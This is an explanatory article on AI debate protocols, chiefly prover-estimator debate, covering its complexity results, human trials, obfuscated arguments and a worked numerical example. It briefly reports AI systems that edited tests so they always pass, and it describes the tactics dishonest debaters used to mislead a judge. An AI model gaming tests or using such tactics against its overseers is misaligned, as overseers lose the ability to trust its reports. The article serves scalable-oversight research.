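# Prover-estimator debate and related protocols: how bounding the gain in each round rewards correct answers

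## Debate as a way to judge answers, and the arguments that defeat it

In AI safety research, debate is a family of proposed training methods in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judge rules on a small part of the argument. The ruling determines both systems' rewards. The aim is to train a system to answer correctly even when nobody could check its answer directly. Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, was designed to fix a weakness found in earlier debate methods during trials with human debaters.

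For some tasks, a program can easily supply the reward by comparing a number with the known solution, running code against tests, or checking a formal proof. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) count such rewards among the main drivers of recent progress in AI. They then describe a task with no such reward, in which an AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The instructions are open-ended, and the agent makes many choices that could reasonably have been different. Some requirements go unstated, for instance that it should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then write up the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished paper and its code. A flawed reward can also teach a system to cheat. In slightly misconfigured coding environments, AI systems have learned to edit the tests so that they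 always pass, and in some cases the dishonesty then spread to settings unrelated to code. Scalable oversight is the general problem of accurately supervising a system whose work is too long or too hard for people to inspect.

### The game of 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original game. Two agents see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Each agent tries to maximise its probability of winning, and one agent's win is the other's loss. After training, the agents can give their answers without debating.

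Their first example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They don't have to compare the beaches, prices and temperatures of every destination. The complete reason for the right answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only one branch. If both agents play well, the way that branch ends is evidence about the rest of the tree. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others.

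Much of the game's theoretical power comes from recursion. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims that together imply it. The challenger, Bob, picks a subclaim he believes is false. Alice then splits that subclaim, and they repeat the process until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to settle.

Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four primes up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob picks 13 to 16. She claims one prime in 13 and 14 and one in 15 and 16, and Bob picks 15 and 16. She says the prime is 15, Bob challenges that, and the judge divides 15 by 3. Whenever a total is false, the count for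 at least one half must also be false, so Bob can follow the error down to a single number. This takes four choices for 16 numbers and $n$ choices for $2^n$ numbers, and the judge only has to add up a few figures and test one number.

Irving and colleagues turned this into a theorem by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one agent can give it a solution to check, it can solve those in NP. Letting a second agent respond extends this to the next level of what is called the polynomial hierarchy, and each further turn adds another level. When the number of turns can grow polynomially, the class is PSPACE, which contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however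 long it takes. Examples include finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns and computing the exact outcome of a deterministic simulation that runs for exponentially many steps.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob needed a great deal of it in the counting game, because he had to count the primes himself to know which half was wrong at each step. For numbers of $n$ bits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps, which is impractical even for modest $n$. They present the complexity results as analogies and do not expect any practical learning algorithm to solve every problem in PSPACE. Their only experiment was small and used images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a handful of pixels, and the two agents competed over which pixels to reveal.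 Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### How little the judge has to read

A polynomial amount of reading can still be a lot, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked in *Debate is efficient with your time* how many bits of the debate and the question a judge must read to decide correctly. They call this minimum the problem's debate query complexity.

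Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main tool is cross-examination, which works for any computation that can be written as a circuit, a network of simple gates with two inputs each. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts the result or points to a single gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit of $s$ gates, the judge needs to read $\log_2 s + 3$ bits: $\log_2 s$ for Bob's pointer, one for the output Alice gave for that gate, and two for the gate's inputs. Instead of reading a whole debate and computing a verdict, the judge can also have Alice write out that computation and let Bob point to a bad step. From this they derive their main theorem, that the problems a judge can decide by reading $O(\log n)$ bits, for a question of $n$ bits, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on the length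 of the question.

It is also close to the best possible. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can read at most $2^\ell$ different positions across all possible runs. So if the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question, $\ell$ must be at least $\log_2 n$. Letting the judge flip coins lowers this bound by at most three bits.

The paper's example is more optimistic than its theorem. It estimates around 20 queries for a million-bit question, whatever the complexity of the problem. Twenty is $\log_2$ of a million, but $O(\log n)$ hides a constant factor. If checking the debate takes a circuit of $n^2$ gates, the bound is about 43 bits, and with $n^5$ gates it is about 103. Both are still tiny for a million-bit question. A stronger assumption, carried over from the 2018 work, is that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues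 leave open the cases where debaters have limited computing power and where the judge's verdict depends on human values instead of a fixed calculation.

### What it means for a debate to work

Results about debate come in the form of guarantees about a game, and a few terms recur in all of them.

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss, so if a ruling gives Alice 0.3, Bob loses 0.3. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) uses a variant in which Alice's expected payoff is the probability that the judge accepts her claim and Bob's is one minus that probability. Because these payoffs always add up to one, the players have the same incentives as in a zero-sum game.

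Completeness guarantees that an honest prover with a correct answer does well against any opponent. In the counting game, if Alice says six and counts every range correctly, Bob has no half with a wrong count to pick. Soundness guarantees that a prover with wrong answers does badly against a suitable opponent. The Alice who said seven loses to a Bob who always picks the half with the wrong count. Soundness, unlike completeness, needs only one good Bob to exist, so much depends on how hard that Bob is to find.

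A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does. Counting correctly is dominant for Alice in the counting game, because no strategy of Bob's can beat it. Rock-paper-scissors has no dominant strategy, because paper beats rock but loses to scissors. If a player must commit to a strategy first and her opponent can see it before he responds, she should choose each move with probability one third, because he could exploit any other commitment. This outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to the strategy that serves her best, given that the follower will respond as well as he can. The follower's best response depends on the leader's commitment. According to Li and colleagues, this makes a Stackelberg guarantee technically much weaker than one based on dominant strategies, and training towards it less stable in practice.

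### Trials with people

The rules of the counting game force Alice to commit to exact figures, but ordinary argument has no such rule. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how a team at OpenAI tested debate on people in the second half of 2019. Two debaters who understood the subject stood in for capable AI systems. The honest one defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The judge knew less than either. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful use of concepts but little mathematics. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

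The early debates were free text, and the crowdsourced workers who judged the transcripts rushed. Even smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour failed to reach the right answer reliably. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, and asked new ones to take control of the conversation. In one exchange about an iceberg of uneven density, the dishonest debater responded to a direct question by asking what "the density varying" meant, then changed the subject.

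So the team imposed a structure. In each round, each debater made an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters and then objected to the other's claims. The next round covered only one disputed objection, and whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate.

This stopped much of the evasion, but dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. In the ice puzzle, one argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with the air, whose total displacement does not change, or only the ice that remains, whose displacement does increase. The debater used the second meaning when challenged on whether the displacement rises, and the first when challenged on whether the water spills. The remedy was a different form of cross-examination from gate-checking, in which a debater may question an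 earlier copy of the opponent that does not know which part of the argument has since come under attack. The copy's answers either settle on one meaning, which makes it possible to locate the flaw, or contradict each other in a way the judge can see. Because people can't be copied as AI systems can, the team had its human debaters rewind the debate when a cross-examination answer came as a surprise. In the theoretical model, this mechanism expands the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, still assuming debaters with unlimited computing power.

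Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported in December 2020 on further tactics and repairs:

- A dishonest debater could make claims that were each true and left a false impression together. The team added a standing question to every round, about which answer the claims so far really supported, so that the honest side could argue about the impression itself.
- A debater could ask the same question again and again and keep the debate from ever reaching a simple claim. Choosing where to go next now cost a small part of the debater's score.
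- If the judge simply rewards the better-looking probability, overconfidence pays. When the honest estimate is 98% and the dishonest one 99.99%, the dishonest one looks better 98% of the time. The team switched to a scoring rule that measures how much evidence the outcome gives for one debater over the other. On a logarithmic scale, the overconfident debater then gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, a loss on average.
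- An honest debater might know that two claims cannot both be true without knowing which is false. Separate estimates of 50% for each fail to express this, so later estimates became conditional on the opponent's earlier answers.

None of these repairs addressed the last problem. In one debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes played both sides. As the honest debater, she was confident that, without friction, the water had to travel equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe. The honest debater was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not find the error.

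### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano use the term "obfuscated argument" for a long, false argument in which only a few steps are wrong and neither debater can feasibly find them, even if both know they exist. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument and two debaters who disagree about how likely it is to contain a flaw, and almost any step the judge checks turns out to be correct.

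A debater can build an argument that defeats debate by splitting a false answer $F$ into claims that are hard to check. The debater picks a related claim $A$ that would support $F$ if it were true, and that has about an even chance of being true if $F is false. The debater then asserts $A$ and $A \Rightarrow F$. Exactly one of these is false, because the implication fails if $A$ is true, but nobody knows which one it is. Next, the debater defends $A$ using another statement $B$ that is equally likely to be true or false, by asserting $B \Rightarrow A$ and $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$, and defends the implication the same way using a statement $C$. Exactly one of the four resulting assertions is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every further level doubles the number of assertions and still leaves only one false assertion.

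A sharper example is that we can know a number is composite without knowing its factors. If 91 were prime, then by a theorem of Fermat, dividing 2 to the power 90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation hasn't produced a factor. The Miller–Rabin test, a stronger version of this check, works quickly for numbers hundreds of digits long, but there is no known efficient method for factoring such numbers.

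Suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime. Any composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, so she only has to claim that no number from 2 to 9 divides 91. She splits this into two subclaims, that there is no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. The second is false. If Bob picks it, she splits the range into 6 to 7 and 8 to 9, and then splits 6 to 7 into 6 and 7. If Bob ends on 7, the judge divides 91 by 7 and Alice loses. Bob can check all eight candidates for 91 in his head, but Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit challenge number with about $2^{1024}$ candidates. Both debaters can run a primality test, so both know that Alice is lying. But neither can tell which half of the first split contains the factor. If Bob could reliably tell, he could factor the number, and RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can do that. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator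 Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example with $q$ intervals at each step instead of two.

Barnes and Christiano largely accept the objection that the judge could just believe the test. An honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a proof of the test's correctness is easy to check and that factoring is hard, so the judge should give more weight to the failure to find an error in the proof than to the failure to find a factor. They offer the example as a simplified picture and do not think it would defeat debate in practice. They were worried because, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and these arguments looked much like honest ones. One partly expanded honest argument already had around 30 nodes, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with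 the honest debater at the ends of such trees.

This evidence comes from cases that a small group worked through on one kind of question. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these arguments was told that nobody had done so systematically. People also disagree about how often obfuscation would arise elsewhere. In the discussion below the 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one contributor argued that weak forms are common, because more work may turn up a better answer to any task that asks for "the best X". The contributor added that in most such cases Bob wins if he gets more resources than Alice. Factoring is unusual because a searcher has no partial answer until he finds a factor.

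The same post describes a possible fix. Bob secretly picks two large primes, multiplies them, and shows the product to a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate. If the copy claims that no interval contains a factor, Bob knows which interval to pick and wins. If it admits that it cannot tell, this casts doubt on Alice's claim to know such things about the original number. For this to work, Bob must be able to create problems with a planted solution, and Alice must be unable to tell them from real ones. This is possible for factoring, but not for puzzles that ask for an input that a cryptographic hash function maps to an output fixed in advance, because nobody can plant a solution to those without first solving the puzzle.

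### Why picking at random does not help

If Bob cannot locate the flaw, he can still pick subclaims at random. In the game about 91, he chooses between two subclaims three times and reaches 7 only if he guesses right each time. His chance is $\frac12 \times \frac12 \times \frac12 = \frac18$, the same as if he had picked one of the eight candidates at random. For RSA-2048, his chance is about $2^{-1024}$.

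In general, let Alice split every claim into $q$ subclaims, over $d$ levels, and suppose that each false claim has exactly one false subclaim beneath it. When the current claim is false, a uniformly random choice lands on the false subclaim with probability $1/q$. This probability, that the next claim examined is false given that the current one is, is the per-round catch chance. If Bob misses once, he is examining a true claim, everything below it is true as well, and Alice wins. He therefore has to be lucky $d$ times in a row:

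$$\underbrace{\frac1q \times \frac1q \times \cdots \times \frac1q}_{d \text{ rounds}} = \frac{1}{q^d}.$$

With ten subclaims and six levels, Bob's chance of finding the flaw is one in a million. An honest Alice always wins, and a dishonest one wins all but one debate in a million, so training only on who won would barely distinguish them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their paper on prover-estimator debate that training would have to run about $q^d$ debates for Bob to catch the flaw once. The complete argument also has $q^d$ claims at its lowest level, so the recursion saves nothing over checking all of them. Doubly-efficient debate, an earlier protocol, has the prover write out the whole argument anyway.

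The calculation assumes a single flaw. If $k$ of the $q^d$ lowest claims are false and Bob still picks at random, his chance of finding a false one rises to $k/q^d$. Barnes and Christiano concluded that one can trust an argument only when a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is small or because it is robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many errors. They also doubted that this covers enough, since they thought many important decisions have no such justification. In complexity terms, debaters limited to polynomial time could support only the conclusions in MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to write out in full, whereas the hope had been to reach PSPACE and beyond.

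### Three meanings of "advantage"

Bob can still respond to an obfuscated argument by saying, truthfully, that each of the $q$ subclaims has a $1/q$ chance of being false. In prover-estimator debate, his whole task is to make such estimates, and the analysis of the protocol concerns how much Alice can win from them in a single round. The word "advantage" has more than one meaning in this analysis.

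The distinguishing advantage measures how much better than chance a test can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the true answers, on average over many questions. Suppose Bob gives a probability of 0.7 to each claim in a large group, and 60% of the claims are true. A test that outputs 1 for "true" and 0 for "false" averages 0.6 on the real answers and 0.7 on answers sampled from Bob's probabilities, so its advantage is the difference, 0.1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this quantity formally in the proof that their protocol is sound.

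The per-round advantage is what a debater can expect to gain in one round. If Alice gains 1 with probability 0.55 and loses 1 otherwise, her advantage is 0.1. The term describes what the proofs do, but the main papers don't define it. The prover-estimator paper refers instead to a per-round reward, and its soundness proof uses a bound on the distinguishing advantage to limit Alice's expected reward in each round.

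In reinforcement learning, the standard way of training a system on rewards, "advantage" means the reward an action earned minus a baseline, usually the system's expected reward. An answer that earns 0.9 on a question where the system's answers average 0.7 has an advantage of 0.2. A training run for debaters may well compute this number, but it is unrelated to the other two meanings of "advantage".

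## The rules of prover-estimator debate, played through once

In prover-estimator debate, Bob becomes the estimator, who only gives probabilities and no longer has to name a false subclaim. Alice, the prover, has to show where his probabilities are wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with code review. Alice is a coding system that submits a large change to a program. In the older kind of debate, Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function through that input, Bob objects to a step that calls a library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the live system runs a different version of the library, which a human can check in a minute. This kind of debate depends on Bob finding the bug. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a short overview of the protocol, describes a change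 that puts all the logic for some task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't locate them, and whoever wrote it probably can't either. Under the new rules, Bob can give low probabilities to the claims that its parts work, and Alice gains only if she can tell which of those probabilities are wrong. She would do better to supply enough tests that the code is probably right even though Bob doubts each test a little.

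### Before the first round

The rules below come from the July 2026 version of the paper, which corrected an error in the main theorem. The question has a yes-or-no answer. Both debaters know the number of levels $d$ and the rule that determines the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims. For example, a claim might hold if all of its subclaims do, or if most of them do. The debaters also know a number $\rho$, which limits how much small errors in the subclaims' probabilities can change the conclusion.

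Alice answers the question. Bob then states the probability that the right answer is yes. A source of randomness that neither debater can influence turns this probability into a definite answer: if Bob said 0.4, it comes up yes 40% of the time. If the drawn answer matches Alice's, she receives

$$r_{\text{init}} = \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}},$$

and otherwise she receives nothing. Her expected initial reward is therefore this amount multiplied by the probability that Bob gave to her answer.

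Alice is rewarded for agreeing with Bob before anyone has checked Bob. Because the game is zero-sum, Bob loses whatever Alice gains, so he has a reason to give her answer a low probability even when he knows it is right. The remaining rounds penalize him for this.

### What happens in a round

The rounds are numbered from $d$ down to 0. Round $k$ starts with a current claim and the probability $\hat p_k$ that Bob has already given it. In the first round, these are the original question and his opening estimate.

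Alice begins by saying whether Bob's estimate is too low, about right or too high, which the protocol records as $a_k = 1$, $0$ or $-1$. Then she splits the claim into $q$ subclaims. Bob answers with a joint distribution, meaning a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Three subclaims have eight combinations, and ten have 1,024. Unlike separate probabilities, a joint distribution can express how subclaims are related, for example that if one is false, another probably is too. In the original 2025 rules, Bob built the same distribution one subclaim at a time, making each estimate conditional on the answers drawn so far.

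The random source now draws one combination from Bob's distribution, and the agreed rule turns it into a verdict on the current claim. Write $M_k = 1$ if the drawn answers make the claim true and $M_k = 0$ if they make it false. Alice receives the consistency reward

$$r_k = \frac{1}{\rho^{\,k}} \times a_k \times (M_k - \hat p_k).$$

The last factor compares Bob's new estimates with his earlier one. Averaged over many draws, $M_k$ is the probability that his new estimates imply for the current claim, while $\hat p_k$ is the probability he gave it before. If he said 0.4 and his new estimates imply 0.9, the difference averages 0.5. If the two agree, the difference averages zero, and so does Alice's gain from the round, whatever she said about the estimate.

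The middle factor makes Alice commit to a direction. With a difference of 0.5, she gains if she said the estimate was too low and loses the same amount if she said it was too high. If she said "about right", she neither gains nor loses. She has to choose before she sees Bob's new estimates, so she can't wait for him to contradict himself and then point it out.

The first factor sets the stakes, which are multiplied by $\rho$ each round so that Alice can make up for earlier losses to Bob by catching him late. With $d = 1$ and $\rho = 1.5$, the initial reward is at most 0.444, the consistency reward at most 0.667 and the last reward at most 1. The first version of the protocol raised the stakes at least fourfold every round.

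In the formal protocol, no human has to judge any of this, because a simple program combines the answers. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's informal description, a judge decides in each round whether Bob's new estimates fit his old one. A debate in ordinary language might need such a judge if nobody can write down exactly how the subclaims bear on the claim.

Alice ends the round by picking the subclaim to debate next. Bob's probability for that subclaim, which is the sum of his probabilities for all the combinations in which it is true, is the estimate tested in the next round. In the proofs, an honest Alice picks the subclaim where this probability is furthest from the truth. She therefore needs to know the right answers to her own subclaims and be able to work out Bob's probability for each one from his joint distribution.

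Round 0 has no further splitting. Alice says again whether Bob's estimate is too low, about right or too high, and the judge rules on the claim directly:

$$r_0 = a_0 \times (\text{ruling} - \hat p_0),$$

where the ruling is 1 for true and 0 for false. Any supporting evidence that the judge needs comes from a copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate. This keeps her from fitting the evidence to the branch that the debate happened to follow, much as cross-examination did in the trials with people. This is the only ruling that the judge makes in the whole debate.

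Alice's payoff is the sum of all these rewards, and Bob's is the negative of that sum. The published list of rules omits the initial reward from the sum, but the proofs include it. Without it, Alice would earn nothing for a right answer that Bob had estimated accurately.

### One debate in numbers

Suppose the question is whether a drug works, and the agreed rule is to answer yes if at least two of three trials hold up. All three do, so the right answer is yes. The debate has one level, and $\rho$ is 1.5, the smallest value that fits a majority of three when all three subclaims are true.

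Alice answers yes. Bob wants to keep her initial reward down, so he says 0.4. The random draw comes up yes 40% of the time, which gives her

$$\frac{0.4}{1.5^2} = 0.178$$

on average. If Bob had said 1, she would have received 0.444.

She says that 0.4 is too low and names the three trials as her subclaims. Bob doesn't want to be far out when the judge rules, so he now gives each trial a probability of 0.8 and treats them as independent. The probability that at least two hold up is then

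$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896,$$

which doesn't fit with his 0.4. Alice's expected consistency reward is

$$\frac{1}{1.5} \times (0.896 - 0.4) = 0.331.$$

In any single debate, she gains 0.4 if the drawn answers uphold the drug and loses 0.267 if they don't, which happens about one time in ten.

Bob is equally wrong about all three trials, so it doesn't matter which one Alice picks. She says that 0.8 is too low, the judge finds that the trial holds up, and she gains $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. Her expected total is 0.708. If Bob had given accurate estimates throughout, she would have got only the initial 0.444, because there would have been no errors to point out. Saying 0.4 at the start saved Bob 0.267, but he lost 0.531 afterwards.

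Bob could have told this lie better. He could keep 0.8 for each trial but claim that trials fail in pairs, with a 70% chance that all three hold up and a 10% chance for each of the three pairs that only those two fail. Each trial belongs to two pairs, so its chance of failing is still 20%, but the chance that a majority hold up drops from 0.896 to 0.7. That cuts the consistency reward to 0.2 and Alice's total to 0.578. Or he could stay consistent with his opening 0.4 by giving each pair a 20% chance of failing. The consistency reward is then zero, but his estimate for each trial falls to 0.6, and he loses 0.4 on the judge's ruling.

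| Bob's estimates | Initial reward | Consistency reward | Judge's ruling | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate throughout | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 0.4, then 0.8 for each trial, independent | 0.178 | 0.331 | 0.2 | 0.708 |
| 0.4, then 0.8 for each trial, failing in pairs | 0.178 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.578 |
| 0.4, then 0.6 for each trial, failing in pairs | 0.178 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.578 |

In the last two rows, Bob has only changed when he takes his loss. Of the four options, being accurate loses him the least. His accuracy would also have left Alice with no payoff if she had given the wrong answer, because the draw would never have matched that answer and she would have found no errors to gain from later.

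### One false subclaim that nobody can find

In the drug example, Alice knew whether each subclaim was true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe the simplest obfuscated argument under the new rules, in which Alice splits a false claim into $q$ subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can do better than guess which one.

In the RSA-2048 example, Alice claims that the number is prime. Bob's primality test shows that it is composite, so he gives her claim a probability of 0 and she gets no initial reward. She then asserts that each of ten ranges contains no factor, and Bob gives each assertion a 1/10 chance of being false.

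The joint distribution matters here because if Bob treated the ten assertions as independent, the chance that all of them were true would be $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, which would contradict his opening estimate of 0. Alice could then earn a reward by saying the 0 was too low. Instead, Bob says that exactly one assertion is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Every combination drawn from this distribution contains a false assertion, so the agreed rule always gives the verdict "not prime" and the consistency reward is zero.

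Alice must now pick a range. Nine times out of ten she picks one with no factor in it, and Bob, who gave it a probability of 0.9, is off by only 0.1. Suppose the judge could settle the matter at this point. If Alice says that Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, an average of

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

If she says that it is too high, both signs reverse and the average is again zero. This average is taken over many such numbers, so she may get lucky on any one of them, but she can't arrange to be lucky on it.

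If the judge can't settle the claim yet, Alice splits her range into ten smaller ones. Bob estimated a 0.9 chance that the whole range is clear, so he now gives a 90% chance that all ten are clear and a 10% chance that exactly one is not. This fits his earlier estimate and gives each small range a 1/100 chance of containing the factor. Whichever one Alice picks next, his estimate will almost certainly be off by only 0.01. In general, his error shrinks from $1/q$ to $1/q^2$ and so on down the levels. With ten subclaims and six levels, his typical error in the last round is one in a million, which was his chance of winning in the old game.

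So Bob does well without finding the factor, and the same ignorance that protected Alice in the old game now keeps her from gaining anything. Proving this for every strategy Alice might use, not just for a randomly placed flaw, requires a more general argument about what she can detect in Bob's estimates.

The example depends on Alice knowing no more than Bob about where the factor is. If she knew which of the ten ranges held it and Bob didn't, she could pick that range and say that his 0.9 was too high. The judge would find the factor, and she would gain 0.9 by exposing the flaw in her own argument. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's overview asked about this case, Irving replied that the paper gives both debaters the same set of heuristics, as if they were two copies of one model or two similar models. He added that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, one should expect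 arguments that she can navigate and Bob can't defend against.

### What the estimator can no longer do

The choice of where to go next now belongs to Alice, and so does the burden of knowing where an error lies. If neither debater can locate one, Bob wins, whereas in the old game Alice did. The price is that Alice's job becomes harder even when she is honest, because Bob can attack a correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims at once. (Li and colleagues give the choice back to Bob in their October 2026 protocol, where he makes it by weighted random sampling.)

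Bob, as the estimator, also can't make arguments of his own. In the holiday debate from Irving and colleagues, he could answer Alice's point about the late passport by bringing up an expedited service. In prover-estimator debate, he can lower his probability that the passport rules out Bali, but the expedited service enters the debate only if Alice makes it one of her subclaims. This does no harm in the formal model, where a valid decomposition guarantees that the right answers to the subclaims give the right answer to the claim. In ordinary argument, Bob might object that Alice has split the question badly or left something out, but under these rules he can express that only by lowering his probability.

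Brown-Cohen and colleagues list argument and counterargument among the features of other methods that their protocol lacks. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, includes the open problem of designing a protocol that brings back counterarguments, and if possible cross-examination, without letting obfuscated arguments back in. It suggests trying techniques from multi-prover interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions several provers who cannot talk to one another. Another open problem on its list is whether an honest prover, Alice, could get by with less accurate knowledge of the probabilities when she decides where the debate should go next.

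## Why a dishonest prover gains almost nothing in any round

In the RSA-2048 debate, Alice gained nothing because she knew no more than Bob about where the factor was. But a dishonest Alice has many other strategies. She might say "too high" only when she spots some pattern in Bob's estimates, or choose her subclaims by a rule that Bob has never seen. The soundness proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers all of these strategies by treating each one as a test of Bob's probabilities. Apart from the initial reward, Alice gains only if she can tell, better than chance, how his probabilities differ from the truth. The proof shows that for any Alice there is a Bob whose probabilities pass her tests, and it bounds how much more computing power he needs than she has.

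### Estimates that pass Alice's tests

The method comes from research on predictions about people. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a medical board that audits a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years. The board can't check whether 0.7 was the right probability for a particular patient, because that patient either survives or doesn't. Instead, it receives a set of patient files, each with an outcome attached. The outcomes are either the real ones or random draws from the program's probabilities. If the board can't tell which kind it has, the outcomes give it no evidence against the program.

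In a debate, Bob takes the place of the program and Alice that of the board. Let $x$ stand for everything in front of Bob when he makes his estimates: the original question, the current claim, his earlier probability for it and Alice's $q$ subclaims. His estimate $h(x)$ gives a probability to each of the $2^q$ combinations of true and false subclaims, while the truth, $g(x)$, gives probability 1 to the right combination. A test $f$ takes $x$, one combination $z$ and Bob's estimate $h(x)$, and returns a number from $-1$ to 1. Its distinguishing advantage is

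$$\mathrm{Adv}_f = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; z \sim g(x)}\big[f(x, z, h(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x,\; z \sim h(x)}\big[f(x, z, h(x))\big].$$

Both terms are averages over the claims that come up in debates. In the first, $z$ is the right combination, and in the second it is a random draw from Bob's distribution. Bob's estimates are indistinguishable from the truth to within $\delta$ if $\mathrm{Adv}_f$ lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ for every test $f$ in a given family. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the family of tests that a small circuit can compute with a few calls to Alice. It includes her verdicts on Bob's estimates and her choice of which subclaim to debate next.

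This is almost the definition that Dwork and colleagues gave, except that their tests return only yes or no and their basic setting has two outcomes instead of $2^q$. They also distinguish four levels of access. At the first level, the board sees only the files and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the program's probability for each patient in the files. At the third, it can run the program on other patients it chooses, and at the fourth, it can read the program's code. Alice's tests belong to the second level because all she sees from Bob is his estimates for the claim under debate.

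At that level, passing the tests amounts to what researchers on algorithmic fairness call multicalibration. Among the patients to whom the program gives 0.7, about 70% survive, and this holds within every group that a simple test can pick out. Dwork and colleagues show that there is always a program of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ that passes every test of size $s$ to within $\varepsilon$. If the tests can also query the program on $m$ questions of their choice, the bound rises to $s \cdot m^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the exponent is some multiple of 100. They also give evidence that the exponent must grow with $1/\varepsilon$, based on a well-studied problem about counting groups of connected points in a network. The proof for debate would therefore have a serious problem if Alice could question Bob freely about claims outside the debate.

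Estimates can pass every efficient test and still be wrong. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no efficient observer can tell the two groups apart. A program that gives every patient a 1/2 probability of survival passes, although it is wrong about all of them. Dwork and colleagues point out that a learned model can be incorrect in this way without any efficient inspection exposing it. Such estimates are still good enough for a debate to be sound, because Alice profits from an error only if she can predict its direction.

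### Correcting the estimates until no test works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that suitable estimates exist by describing a procedure that would produce them:

1. Start by giving every combination of answers the same probability, $1/2^q$.
2. Look for a test $f$ whose advantage is at least $\delta$ in either direction. If there is none, stop.
3. Otherwise, correct every estimate a little in the direction that the test points to, replacing $h(x,z)$ with $h(x,z) + s \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\mathrm{Adv}_f) \cdot f(x,z,h(x))$, where $s$ is a small step size.
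4. The corrected numbers may no longer be probabilities that add up to one, so replace them with the nearest ones that do. Then go back to step 2.

Suppose the question is whether a large random number is prime, and Bob starts at 0.5 for every number. One test returns 1 if the number is even and the answer is "prime", and 0 otherwise. It averages 0 on the right answers and 0.25 on draws from Bob's estimates, because half of the numbers are even and half of the draws come out "prime". The advantage is $-0.25$, so the correction lowers Bob's probability for even numbers and doesn't change it for odd ones. With $\delta = 0.01$, this test stops qualifying once his probability for even numbers is below 2%. The next corrections come from a test for multiples of three, and so on. If Alice can run the Miller–Rabin test, the family also includes tests that use it, and Bob's estimates end up close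 to the truth for nearly all numbers.

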